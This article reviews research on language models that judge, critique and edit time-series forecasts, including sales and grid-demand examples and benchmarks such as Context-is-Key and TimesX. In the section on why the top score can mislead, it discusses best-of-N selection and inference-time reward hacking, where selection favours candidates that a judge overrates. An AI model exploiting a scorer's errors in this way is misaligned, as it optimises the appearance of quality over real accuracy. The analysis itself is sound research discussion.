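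For the first experiment, the team built artificial series by adding together one to four simple curves, such as waves, steps and straight lines. Half of the 500 forecasts in each test were the true continuation of the series. The team damaged the other half by moving them up or down, changing their slope, adding spikes, or stretching or compressing their cycles. They kept only the three quarters of the damaged forecasts with the largest errors, so that the damage would be visible.

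The results are F1 scores, which penalise both missed faults and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. The best models scored above 0.9 on wrong slopes and did fairly well on shifts and spikes. They did poorly on stretched and compressed cycles, which the human expert had little trouble detecting. A forecast with stretched cycles can have the right level and peak height, so the model has to compare the distances between peaks to find the fault. On a mixture of all four kinds of fault, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88, while the expert scored 0.97.

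The newer Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models are much stronger than all three, but the result suggests that a generally better model is not necessarily a better judge of forecasts.

The test was also easier than judging real forecasts, because every undamaged forecast was the exact continuation of a smooth curve. In practice, a judge has to compare forecasts that are all somewhat wrong.

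A second experiment added the dates of a past and a coming sales promotion to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best, with an F1 score of 0.84. All the models had the most trouble when the past promotion had raised sales and the forecast lacked a spike for the next one. Bhan and colleagues find this especially concerning because a retailer would need the system for exactly such cases. A missing spike is harder to detect than an unjustified one, which is visible on the plot, because the model must connect the date in the text with the earlier rise in sales.

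### Real sales forecasts

The team then used 1,000 product series from the M5 retail forecasting competition. Each plot showed 120 days of sales and the median, 10th and 90th percentiles of a 28-day forecast by Chronos. At first the models rejected the vast majority of the forecasts, so the team told them to flag only obvious mismatches. The share they flagged then ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

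Bhan and colleagues measured error as the CRPS divided by the product's total sales. For every model, the flagged forecasts had a higher median error than the unflagged ones, by 17 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 30 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. But the distributions overlap a good deal. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen flagged forecast has a higher error than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 69 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62 per cent for Claude Opus 4, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

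Even this may overstate the models' ability to judge forecasts. Some products sell so erratically that any forecast of them will have a large error, and a model could have identified these products from their sales history alone. To rule this out, one would have to show the model a better and a worse forecast for the same product.

One published example of a correct flag suggests that erratic history influenced the verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected the forecast because it "fails to capture the significant volatility" of past sales. But a median forecast should normally be smoother than the history. In the solar example, a flat forecast had a smaller error than one with invented swings. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles should reflect the volatility, so the criticism is fair only if that range was too narrow.

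People make the same mistake. In a 1995 laboratory experiment cited in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018), participants made their forecasts about as noisy as the past data. Resemblance to the past is still useful, though. *Forecast selection and representativeness* (2023) turned it into a statistical criterion that doesn't require outcomes, and choosing models by it improved forecasts on many series.

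Petropoulos and colleagues also measured how well people choose between forecasts by eye. They showed 693 participants, including professional forecasters, 32 series and the forecasts of four statistical models. Random choice would have given an average MASE of 1.104 (calculated with the plain naive forecast, not the seasonal one). People who simply picked a forecast reached 1.031. People who instead decided whether the series had a trend and whether it had seasonality, which together determine the model, reached 0.982. A standard selection algorithm did slightly better, at 0.971, but people avoided the worst of the four models more often.

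### Searching for a forecast that fits the text

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) also uses specific questions, but it uses the answers to build a forecast instead of only flagging bad ones. A time-series foundation model, either Chronos or TimesFM, supplies all the numbers, and the language model reads the accompanying text and may only choose among them. This prevents errors of scale, such as when a language model asked to forecast the percentage of patients with flu-like illness apparently gave the number of patients instead.

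The method divides the horizon into up to eight blocks. For each block, the foundation model generates eight continuations of the forecast so far. With eight blocks, there are about 16.8 million possible forecasts, too many to score. The program instead uses Monte Carlo tree search to complete and score 64 forecasts, and earlier scores help determine where it searches next.

The language model has two jobs. As the Ranker, it first decides whether the text is relevant to the current block. If so, it orders the proposed continuations from most to least consistent with the text, and the program converts the order into weights:

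$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{-\text{rank}(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-\text{rank}(b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the forecast so far and $a$ is one of the continuations. With eight continuations, the first choice gets a weight of 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09. If the text is irrelevant to the block, the program picks a continuation at random, so that news about Friday does not affect the forecast for Monday.

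As the Judge, the language model receives a finished forecast with the text and the recent history. It works through three steps and then gives a score from 0 to 9:

1. It looks for a specific, testable claim in the text about the forecast period and derives the values to expect.
2. It compares the forecast with these values at the affected steps only.
3. It checks whether the rest of the forecast is a believable continuation of the history.

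A score of 8 or 9 means the forecast clearly shows the claimed effect, with the right direction, size and timing. A 0 or 1 means the forecast moves the opposite way, breaks a stated limit or is numerically absurd. If the text contains no testable claim, the score depends on how closely the forecast matches the level, trend and cycles of the history.

The program does not use the digit itself. It reads the probability that the model assigns to each digit and computes the average, which can separate two forecasts that would both have received a 7:

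$$s(\tau) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k \, P(\text{score} = k \mid c, \tau)$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the finished forecast and $c$ is the text. To choose a continuation where the text is relevant, the search takes the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{W_a}{N_a} + \frac{1.25 \sqrt{n}}{1 + N_a} \, \pi(a \mid s)$$

$N_a$ counts how often the search has taken continuation $a$ from this point, and $W_a$ adds up the Judge's scores for the forecasts that resulted. The total number of visits to all the continuations at this point is $n$, which counts as 1 if there have been none. The first term is therefore the average score so far, set to 0 for an untried continuation. The second is a bonus for continuations that the Ranker placed high and the search has rarely tried. After each finished forecast, the program updates every step on its path:

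$$N_a \leftarrow N_a + 1, \qquad W_a \leftarrow W_a + s(\tau)$$

### One pass through the tree

Suppose the grid operator needs an eight-day forecast starting Monday, in two four-day blocks, and has read that a large factory will close on Friday. For simplicity, suppose also that the foundation model proposes three continuations per block instead of eight.

The Ranker finds the news irrelevant to Monday through Thursday, so the program picks one of the three continuations at random. The foundation model, which has no information about the factory, completes the forecast with normal demand from Friday on. The Judge scores this forecast 2.4, so the chosen first block now has $N = 1$ and $W = 2.4$.

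On a later pass, the program picks the same first block. The foundation model proposes three continuations for Friday to Monday, in which demand falls, stays level or rises. This time the news is relevant, and the Ranker ranks them in that order, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the search has tried none of them, their values are 1.25 times the weights, or 0.83, 0.31 and 0.11. The program picks the falling continuation. The Judge gives a 20 per cent probability to a score of 6, 50 per cent to 7 and 30 per cent to 8, for an average of 7.1. The falling continuation now has $N = 1$ and $W = 7.1$. The first block has $N = 2$ and $W = 9.5$, and its average has risen from 2.4 to 4.75.

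When the search next reaches this point, the falling continuation has a value of 7.1 + 0.42 = 7.52, while the level one still has 0.31. The level continuation's bonus grows so slowly that the level continuation would overtake the falling one only after more than 500 visits, and the whole search has 64 visits.

Under the published formula, with the default settings and eight continuations, the program would try the Ranker's second choice only if the first averaged below about 2.2 out of 9. Nguyen and colleagues write that the Judge's scores can override the Ranker's order, but the formula allows this only when the first choice is very bad. Their program made about 40 Ranker calls per forecast, one for each point where it requested new continuations, so it still explored a range of paths. The variety may come from the random choices made where the text is irrelevant, or from expanding eight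 points in parallel, which the formula does not cover.

The factory example also depends on luck, because the foundation model has to propose a fall in demand without any input that suggests one. If none of its proposals falls far enough, the search cannot find a good forecast. A critic that specifies edits does not have this limitation.

When the search ends, the program chooses from its 64 finished forecasts. If the task requires a single forecast, it combines each forecast's score with the average scores along its path, shortlists the best five, and returns whichever of the five is closest to the geometric median of all 64, which is roughly the centre of the pool. If the task requires a probability forecast, the program draws 25 forecasts from the tree, favouring the paths the search took most often.

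### What the Judge contributes

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks. Context-is-Key has 71 tasks with texts that contain information missing from the history. Its error score is a form of CRPS that gives extra weight to the period the text is about and penalizes forecasts that break stated limits. Time-MMD pairs series from nine domains, such as health and energy, with published reports, and the team scored it by mean squared error. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as Ranker and Judge, and lower scores are better.

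| Method | Context-is-Key, Chronos | Context-is-Key, TimesFM | Time-MMD, Chronos | Time-MMD, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model alone | 0.274 | 0.254 | 1.883 | 0.863 |
| Judge scores 64 separate forecasts | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Full method | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.744 | 0.772 |
| Full method without the Ranker | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.946 | 0.751 |

With all four language models tested, the full method matched or beat the foundation model alone on both benchmarks. The most striking gain is the 60 per cent reduction in error for Chronos on Time-MMD, but much of it may not come from judging the forecasts. The foundation model's result there uses one random sample per forecast, while the full method returns a fairly central forecast out of 64. Even if a model's samples are spread exactly like the real outcomes, a random sample has twice the expected squared error of the average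 of all samples.

Agriculture also distorts the comparison. Chronos on its own produced some wild samples there and had an error of 35.0, against 0.31 for the full method. Without agriculture, the reduction shrinks from 60 to about 36 per cent.

No ablation removes the Judge or replaces its scores with random numbers. With random scores, the program would still return the most central of five forecasts, which would usually be better than one picked at random. The Time-MMD results therefore cannot show how much the Judge adds. Returning the forecast closest to the centre of all 64, without using any scores, would be an equally useful comparison and would need almost no extra computation.

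The comparison on Context-is-Key is fairer, because the foundation model also supplies 25 samples there. The full method's gain was only 1 to 6 per cent, and it does not seem to come from the Judge. When the Judge scored separate forecasts and the program kept the 25 best, the result was slightly worse than with no selection. The version without the Ranker, which still had the Judge, did even worse. That version followed the foundation model's own probabilities instead of the Ranker's order, which may also have worsened its result. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the Judge's scores are useful by themselves.

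The Ranker may do better because it sees the candidates side by side. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when six models checked written explanations of artificial series. The models picked the correct explanation out of three in 41 to 84 per cent of cases. When they had to classify a single explanation as correct, partly correct or wrong, they were right in 29 to 72 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent on both tasks. No model did better with a single explanation than with three.

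The benefit of the tree search is less certain. With Chronos on Context-is-Key, the full method scored 0.260, an ablation without the search scored 0.269, and separately judged forecasts scored 0.277. The last two setups are described in almost the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.008, about as much as the 0.009 gain from the search. On Time-MMD, the search lowered the error by a little over 1 per cent compared with separate judging, but took 98 seconds per forecast instead of 22.

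The best score on Context-is-Key, 0.220, came from Qwen2.5-7B reasoning step by step and writing the numbers itself, which is the approach Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid. The other three language models scored between 0.32 and 0.59 this way, so keeping the numbers under the foundation model's control is safer with a weak model. It also limits the damage from misleading text. When the team added sentences from unrelated tasks, the error rose by 20 to 29 per cent for direct forecasts and changed by about 2 per cent for the full method. These gains may be smaller in practice, since *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) found that real texts help much less than synthetic ones that contain exactly the information a forecaster needs.

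### What a judge can check in advance

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that one can check immediately whether forecasts of events are consistent with each other, but can check their accuracy only once the outcomes are known. The grid operator's judge could check on Sunday that forecast demand never exceeds what the lines can carry, that it falls when the factory closes, and that the fall begins on Friday, not Thursday. It could also check a plan's statements about the past, such as a claim that demand has peaked every Monday. An ordinary program can enforce the limits with certainty, while a language model is useful for the checks that require reading.

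The verifier can misread the numbers. In the test by Sivalingam and colleagues, the models almost never wrote a correct explanation of a change in volatility, although they recognised a correct one more often than chance. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge such explanations reliably, but this overstates the ability of the weaker models they tested, which scored close to chance.

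These checks also assume that the text is right about the future. If the factory postpones its closure, the judge will have rejected the accurate forecasts and kept the wrong ones. Even true news often has less effect than expected. In the experiment by Mombaerts and colleagues, the guidance that Claude wrote from past errors allowed for only half the expected effect of a news event. The Judge of Nguyen and colleagues, however, gives its top scores only to forecasts that show the full claimed effect.

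No check on Sunday can reveal noise or an unannounced shock. Suppose demand on Tuesday will be either 90 or 110 megawatts, with equal probability, and nothing in the history or the news indicates which. A perfect blind judge would have to give forecasts of 90 and 110 the same score, although one will be exact and the other will miss by 20. Some judges avoid this problem by being only partly blind. In *SEER* (2026), the judge receives a list of events that happened during the forecast period, which nobody has on Sunday, but does not see the true values.

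Even with a backtest, it is hard to tell which of several forecasts will be best on a particular occasion. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave foundation models altered versions of the same history, such as a shortened one, and ranked the versions by backtest. For Chronos-2, the typical correlation between this ranking and the true ranking was 0.63 across a whole dataset but only 0.25 for a single forecast.

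The quality of a written explanation is a much better guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy than to whether a single forecast will be right. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scored the explanations of 1,770 people in forecasting tournaments, and the scores had a correlation of 0.51 with each person's overall accuracy. The best of the older text measures in the comparison had a correlation of 0.28 with a person's overall accuracy, but only 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

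### Why the top score can mislead

A judge that usually identifies bad forecasts can still do harm when it selects one from a large pool. With Chronos, low scores from Nguyen and colleagues' Judge indicated poor forecasts, but forecasts with high scores differed little in accuracy. With TimesFM, whose proposals were more alike, the scores were almost unrelated to the error.

Imagine that 10 per cent of a model's forecasts are good and get an 8 from the judge. Another 1 per cent are bad but look very convincing, perhaps because they show a dramatic response to a news story, and get a 9. The rest are ordinary and score lower. If the program keeps the forecast with the highest score, the result depends on the number of candidates:

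| Candidates | Chance of keeping a good forecast | Chance of keeping a convincing bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 20 | 72% | 18% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 128 | 28% | 72% |

More candidates help at first because the pool is more likely to contain a good forecast. Beyond a certain number, they mainly make it more likely that the pool contains a forecast the judge overrates, so the chosen forecast gets worse as the pool grows further. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a milder problem, in which the option with the highest estimate disappoints on average, even though the estimates are unbiased, but may still be the best one available.

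Researchers have studied the same problem in language models that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) traces it to scoring errors among rare, extreme answers. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality can rise steadily as selection gets stronger, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The pattern depends on how the scoring errors are distributed, so a trial with five candidates cannot show what will happen with a hundred.

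Nguyen and colleagues found that on Context-is-Key, the forecasts that the Judge scored highest became less accurate as the pool grew, which they attribute to "over-scored outliers". The full method's error stayed almost constant. The method draws forecasts from paths that did well repeatedly, so one inflated score has less influence.

It may therefore be better to use scores to reject the worst candidates and then average several of the others. Choudhry and colleagues do this with backtest scores, averaging the original forecast with up to three that beat it on past data. This lowered the MASE of Chronos-2 by about 1 per cent on one benchmark, whereas averaging all the candidates raised it by 5 per cent. When they chose candidates at random, a control that Nguyen and colleagues left out, the MASE rose by 4.8 per cent, so the gain in Choudhry and colleagues' method does depend on the scores.

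## Revising an existing forecast on a critic's advice

A critic can recommend a change that no candidate forecast contains, whereas a judge only selects among the candidates. For example, the critic might recommend lowering Friday's demand forecast by 10 megawatts because the factory will be closed. A language model then edits the forecast made by a specialist model such as TimesFM. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* tested two such loops on real data and found that they made the forecasts less accurate.

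The paper introduces a benchmark called TimesX, with 190 series of search interest, commodity prices and exchange rates, the same three kinds that Mombaerts and colleagues used. Each task again provides 96 past values and asks for the next 12. The accompanying text describes the series, lists coming holidays, summarises related series and reports the ten most recent events announced before the forecast period. All the forecast periods in the main test start in July 2024 or later, after the end of the tested models' training data. The team ran the language models ten times on each of the 2,434 tasks.

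### How the critic loop works

TimesFM-2.5 makes the first forecast from the numbers alone. The loop then works as follows:

1. A critic examines the current forecast and suggests changes, working from text, a plot or both.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, receives the suggestions with the context and the current forecast, and edits the forecast.
3. The edited forecast goes back to the critic, and the cycle repeats up to a maximum number of rounds.
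4. The loop returns the forecast from the last round.

The paper does not specify the maximum number of rounds or the critic's prompt. As described, the critic does not see the true future values, so it gives advice without knowing the forecast's actual errors. The loop also has no score for comparing rounds, so it returns the last forecast even if an earlier one was better.

In one version, Gemini edits the forecast by calling any of 13 functions, which can shift or scale it, add or change a trend, smooth it, add or remove a seasonal pattern, rescale the values or clip outliers. None of the published functions takes a date, so the grid operator could lower the whole week but not Friday alone. Some are also risky, such as standardising, which normally gives a forecast an average of zero and would turn an oil price of 80 dollars into values around 0.

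In the other version, Gemini writes Python code that can change the forecast for a single date. The prompt includes the instruction "be creative with your adjustments", and its sample code multiplies every value by some factor. If the code fails to run, Gemini gets up to three attempts.

The team also tested text edits, in which Gemini receives the TimesFM forecast as a list of dates and values and rewrites the list once, without a critic.

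### Worse than leaving the forecast alone

The table shows each method's MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive baseline on the same windows, averaged across series with a geometric mean. A value below 1 means that the method beat the baseline over the forecast period, which is not necessarily true of an ordinary MASE. The rank is the method's average position among the 13 methods tested.

| Method | Error | Average rank |
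|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 alone | 0.645 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.650 | 6.6 |
| Function edits, with critic | 0.720 | 7.7 |
| Code edits, with critic | 0.713 | 7.0 |
| Text edits, one pass | 0.653 | 5.6 |
| Average of TimesFM and GPT-4o | 0.627 | 4.7 |
| Average of TimesFM and Gemini | 0.619 | 4.2 |

Function edits raised the error of TimesFM by 12 per cent, and code edits raised it by 11 per cent. Both methods also did worse than Gemini without TimesFM. Text edits made little difference, while a plain average of the TimesFM and Gemini forecasts lowered the error by 4 per cent.

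The last figure needs a correction. For every commodity from aluminium to ethanol in the published tables, the error of the "average" equals Gemini's error to three decimals. The two also have the same rank in all six commodity domains. The figures for these series therefore seem to be Gemini's alone. The average of TimesFM and GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, and its error of 0.627 is still lower than that of any edit.

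Both loops failed mainly on prices, ranking ninth or lower out of 13 in all seven commodity and currency domains. They did better on search interest, where function edits ranked first for traffic-related topics. Daily prices move almost at random, so an edit has little to correct and can easily add a false trend. Claude warned against this in the guidance text it wrote for Mombaerts and colleagues.

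Results for single series show how large the damage could be:

| Series | TimesFM | Gemini | Function edits | Code edits | Text edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for cybersecurity | 0.879 | 0.994 | 0.693 | 0.867 | 0.787 |
| Searches for Christmas gifts | 0.306 | 0.098 | 0.445 | 0.426 | 0.285 |
| Searches for Black Friday deals | 0.552 | 0.571 | 1.222 | 1.594 | 0.374 |
| Price of aluminium | 0.873 | 0.795 | 1.259 | 1.821 | 0.528 |
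| Price of diammonium phosphate | 0.818 | 0.711 | 1.681 | 3.869 | 0.609 |

The most revealing case is searches for Christmas gifts. Gemini's own forecast had less than a third of TimesFM's error, so the model clearly had information about when people search for them. But the loop failed to turn that information into a good edit, and the error went up when Gemini revised the TimesFM forecast on the critic's advice.

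The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the critic, because the two loops also differ from text edits in running several rounds and in how they edit the forecast. The team could have separated these causes by running function edits without a critic or by reporting the error after each round, but did neither.

### Newer models

Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, so its failure might be weak evidence about current ones. The same five researchers later tested newer models as editors in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), using an updated TimesX with forecast periods after January 2025. Each model edited the TimesFM forecast in a single pass, without a critic. The table gives the mean absolute error relative to the seasonal naive forecast for the same period. TimesFM alone had a relative error of 0.788.

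| Model | Forecasting alone | Editing TimesFM | Averaged with TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.760 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.812 | 0.820 | 0.755 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 0.947 | 0.915 | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.807 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.022 | 0.950 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.261 | 1.151 | 0.944 |

Only GPT-5 improved on TimesFM's forecasts by editing them, and by less than 1 per cent. Averaging was at least as good as editing for every model, except that editing gave a lower squared error with GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, so it probably avoided some very large misses. Stronger models have since appeared and may edit better.

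### Why edits so easily do harm

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* reports that the errors of the edited forecasts are more spread out than TimesFM's and include more extreme outliers. The team suspects that this is due to the randomness of language models and to edits that do not preserve the original forecast's structure over time. Both causes are plausible, but the paper does not test either one separately.

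Simple arithmetic also works against the editor. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CastFlow*, give a formula for how an edit changes the squared error:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(e_h-\Delta_h)^2-\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Delta_h^2-2\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h\Delta_h$$

Here $e_h$ is the amount by which the original forecast was too low at step $h$, and $\Delta_h$ is the amount the editor adds. The edit helps if the result is negative. For a single step, the edit must move the forecast toward the true value and be less than twice the size of the original error.

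Suppose TimesFM forecasts 100 megawatts for Friday and demand turns out to be 96. Lowering the forecast by 4 would eliminate the error, and lowering it by 7 would still reduce the error to 3. Lowering it by 10 would increase the error from 4 to 6, even though the editor was right that demand would fall. The range of helpful edits is narrower when the original forecast is more accurate.

Averaging is a cautious edit of this kind, since it moves the TimesFM forecast only halfway towards the language model's. If Gemini forecast 92 megawatts for the same Friday, the average would be exactly right. Averaging does not help with every model, however. The average of TimesFM and Moirai-2.0, another time-series foundation model, had an error of 0.668 on TimesX, higher than TimesFM alone.

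Liu and colleagues provide figures that fit this account. They generated five independent edits for each forecast and counted how many lowered the error:

| Edits out of five that helped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts | 29.2% | 9.9% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 35.1% |

Overall, about 53 per cent of the edits helped. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which generated the edits, raised the average error from 0.788 to 0.820 when it edited without training. The harmful edits must therefore have raised the error by more than the helpful ones lowered it.

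The five edits also tended to succeed or fail together. If each had an independent 53 per cent chance of helping, all five would help for only about 4 per cent of forecasts, and none would help for about 2 per cent. Liu and colleagues regard the cases where all five helped as easy ones with a clear signal in the text. Alternatively, the model may usually make the same edit five times, with that edit right only slightly more often than wrong. In that case, asking the model again and acting only when its answers agree would not prevent many bad edits.

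### When the text contains the answer

Code edits look much better on Context-is-Key, the benchmark with synthetic texts that Nguyen and colleagues also used. There the overall ranking is reversed, with code edits first, Gemini second and TimesFM last. The breakdown by type of text is more informative:

| What the text is about | TimesFM alone | Gemini alone | Code edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
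| The history | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Facts that do not change over time | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Related series | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Causes | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Code edits beat TimesFM by a large margin only for texts about the future. For texts about causes, TimesFM alone did best. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* attributes this reversal to how the benchmark was built. The benchmark's creators wrote very specific texts and used code to change the series to match them. If a text says that demand will double on two given days, the editor only has to write the line of code that doubles it.

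Real news is rarely so specific. An announcement that an oil producer will extend its production cuts is relevant to the price of petrol, but it doesn't specify how many cents to add to the forecast. On TimesX, Gemini's error fell from 0.787 to 0.670 when it received dates and holidays as well as a description of the series. Adding news events didn't reduce the error further (0.674), but then adding summaries of related series reduced it to 0.650.

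The Context-is-Key result is still useful to someone who has specific information. If a factory tells the grid operator that it will use 10 megawatts less from Friday, a code edit is a sensible way to add this to the forecast.

### Whether models carry out correct advice

Even perfect advice doesn't help if the editor doesn't follow it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), using written texts instead of forecasts because a program can check a text and report exactly what is wrong with it. In one kind of task, the model had to write a text with an exact number of words, including certain required ones. After each failed draft, the program reported every remaining fault, for instance that the text was seven words too long. The model could revise up to eight times.

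The team tested 19 models. Seven ran through online services: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus and Llama 3.1 70B. The other twelve were smaller open models: Llama 3.1 8B, six versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 9B, Falcon-H1 7B, GLM-4 9B, Granite 3.3 8B and Ministral 8B. The average success rate across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows some of the models' success rates in the exact-length task.

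| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 revisions | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.3% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 7.1% |

For the strongest models, these rounds of feedback raised the success rate far more than resampling could have. Nine fresh drafts from GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a 5.2 per cent chance of success, would have produced a success at most 38 per cent of the time. With feedback, the model succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, Qwen3 4B would have succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time with fresh drafts, and it succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time with feedback, so the feedback may not have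 helped.

When Jiang and colleagues asked one of the weaker models, a version of Qwen3, to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20, it typically left the length unchanged. In 79 to 90 per cent of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model repeated one of its earlier drafts word for word. This resembles the anchoring that Verma found in program repair. For Llama 3.1 8B, another weaker model, deleting the earlier conversation raised the share of stuck runs that produced a new draft in the next step by 42 percentage points, but it raised the share that ended in success by only 11 points.

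A forecast editor based on a small model may therefore fail even when the critic is right. Following exact instructions was almost a solved problem for the best models tested, and stronger models have appeared since. In forecasting, it is harder to get such instructions before the outcome is known.

### Permission to change nothing

An editor should sometimes leave the forecast alone, because its change may not help. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* tested two additions to the prompt for text edits, using the last three windows of each series. The first was an example from the recent past of the same series, with its context, the TimesFM forecast and the true values that followed. The second was a sentence that allowed the model to keep the initial forecast if it was not confident about the revision.

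| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Text edits | 0.782 |
| TimesFM alone | 0.750 |
| Gemini alone | 0.748 |
| Text edits with one past example | 0.737 |
| Average of TimesFM and Gemini | 0.712 |
| Text edits with one past example and the no-change option | 0.707 |

Adding a past example and the option to change nothing moved text edits from the worst method to the best. The example accounted for 0.045 of the improvement and the option for 0.030. The paper states that both versions with an example beat averaging, but by its figures only the version that also had the no-change option did, and only by 0.005.

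The example may help because it is a small backtest. If it shows that TimesFM's last forecast was too low, the model can raise the next one.

Allowing the model to leave a forecast unchanged is probably not enough by itself. The prompt for function edits already let the model call no function if the forecast was reasonable, but function edits had the highest error of the three editing methods in the main test. The team did not test the no-change option without the example, or report how often the model chose that option.

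### Training on edits that helped

Liu and colleagues went further and trained a model to decide when to edit. Their method, PostTime, builds its training examples from past forecasts whose outcomes are known:

1. TimesFM forecasts a past window.
2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which doesn't see the outcome, writes five edits with its reasons.
3. A program compares each edit with the true values and keeps up to three that lowered the error.
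4. If none did, the program adds a fallback example, which keeps the TimesFM forecast and explains that the context does not support a reliable change.

From 4,587 windows, this produced 8,798 helpful edits and 1,275 fallback examples. Liu and colleagues used them to train Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out edits and receives a reward for each. The reward depends on how much the edit improves on TimesFM:

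$$R = 0.5 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE of the edited forecast}}{\text{MAE of the TimesFM forecast}}\right)$$

An edit that changes nothing earns 0.5, a perfect forecast earns 1, and a forecast with at least twice TimesFM's error earns 0, the minimum.

Before training, Gemma's edits raised the error of TimesFM from 0.788 to 0.877. After training, they lowered it to 0.738, which is lower than any of the larger models achieved by editing or averaging. On 11 series not used in training, the trained model had an error of 0.746, compared with 0.777 for TimesFM. Averaging the forecasts of TimesFM and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower error on those series, 0.742, and required no training.

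Most of the improvement over TimesFM didn't depend on checking the edits against the outcomes. In a comparison without reinforcement learning, training on the three best helpful edits gave an error of 0.761, while training on three edits chosen at random from the five gave 0.767. Perhaps the trained model learned the teacher's typical edit without its occasional extreme ones.

Training on difficult cases helped avoid large misses. When Liu and colleagues trained only on forecasts for which at least four of the five edits had helped, the 99th percentile of squared error was 3.7 times the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 2.6 times for TimesFM alone. Including cases where only one to three edits had helped reduced the figure to 1.81, and adding the fallback examples reduced it to 1.74.

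The trained editor did worse when the explanations it was trained on were written with hindsight. Its error was 0.789, no better than TimesFM's, when the model that wrote the explanations could see the true outcome, and 0.781 when it could not. The difference is small, but it is a reason to test the TFRBench references before using them as training data, since the loop that wrote them could look up events in the forecast period.

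The final model left 22 per cent of forecasts unchanged on familiar series and 17 per cent on new ones. It did so more often when the history was smooth and the nearest reported event was further away, which seems sensible. Liu and colleagues do not report whether editing the unchanged forecasts would have made them worse.

### A large effect of reflection in CastFlow

The CastFlow results seem to contradict the evidence against critics. In CastFlow, xAI's Grok 4 chooses which diagnostic tools to run on the history. One tool supplies a weighted average of several specialist forecasts. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Pan and colleagues trained for this task, then uses the diagnostics to revise that average.

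In the next stage, called reflection, a program first checks whether the answer contains the right number of usable values. Grok 4 then checks whether the forecast is consistent with the diagnostics, without access to the outcome. If either check fails, the system tries again with feedback. If every attempt fails, it uses an earlier answer with a valid format or, if there is none, the average of the specialist forecasts.

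Removing reflection increased the error on all ten datasets. For wind power, the mean squared error rose from 1,719.99 to 5,102.29. Pan and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of Grok 4's criticism from the effects of the format checks and the handling of failed answers.

The size of the increase suggests that their caution is justified. Without reflection, the system did worse on wind power than 20 of the 21 competing methods, even though it still started from the average of the specialist forecasts. Removing all the tools, including the one that supplies this average, raised the error only to 3,517.03. The lack of a critic alone should not make a forecaster that starts from a good average do so badly. Missing values or numbers on the wrong scale in its answers would explain the result better.

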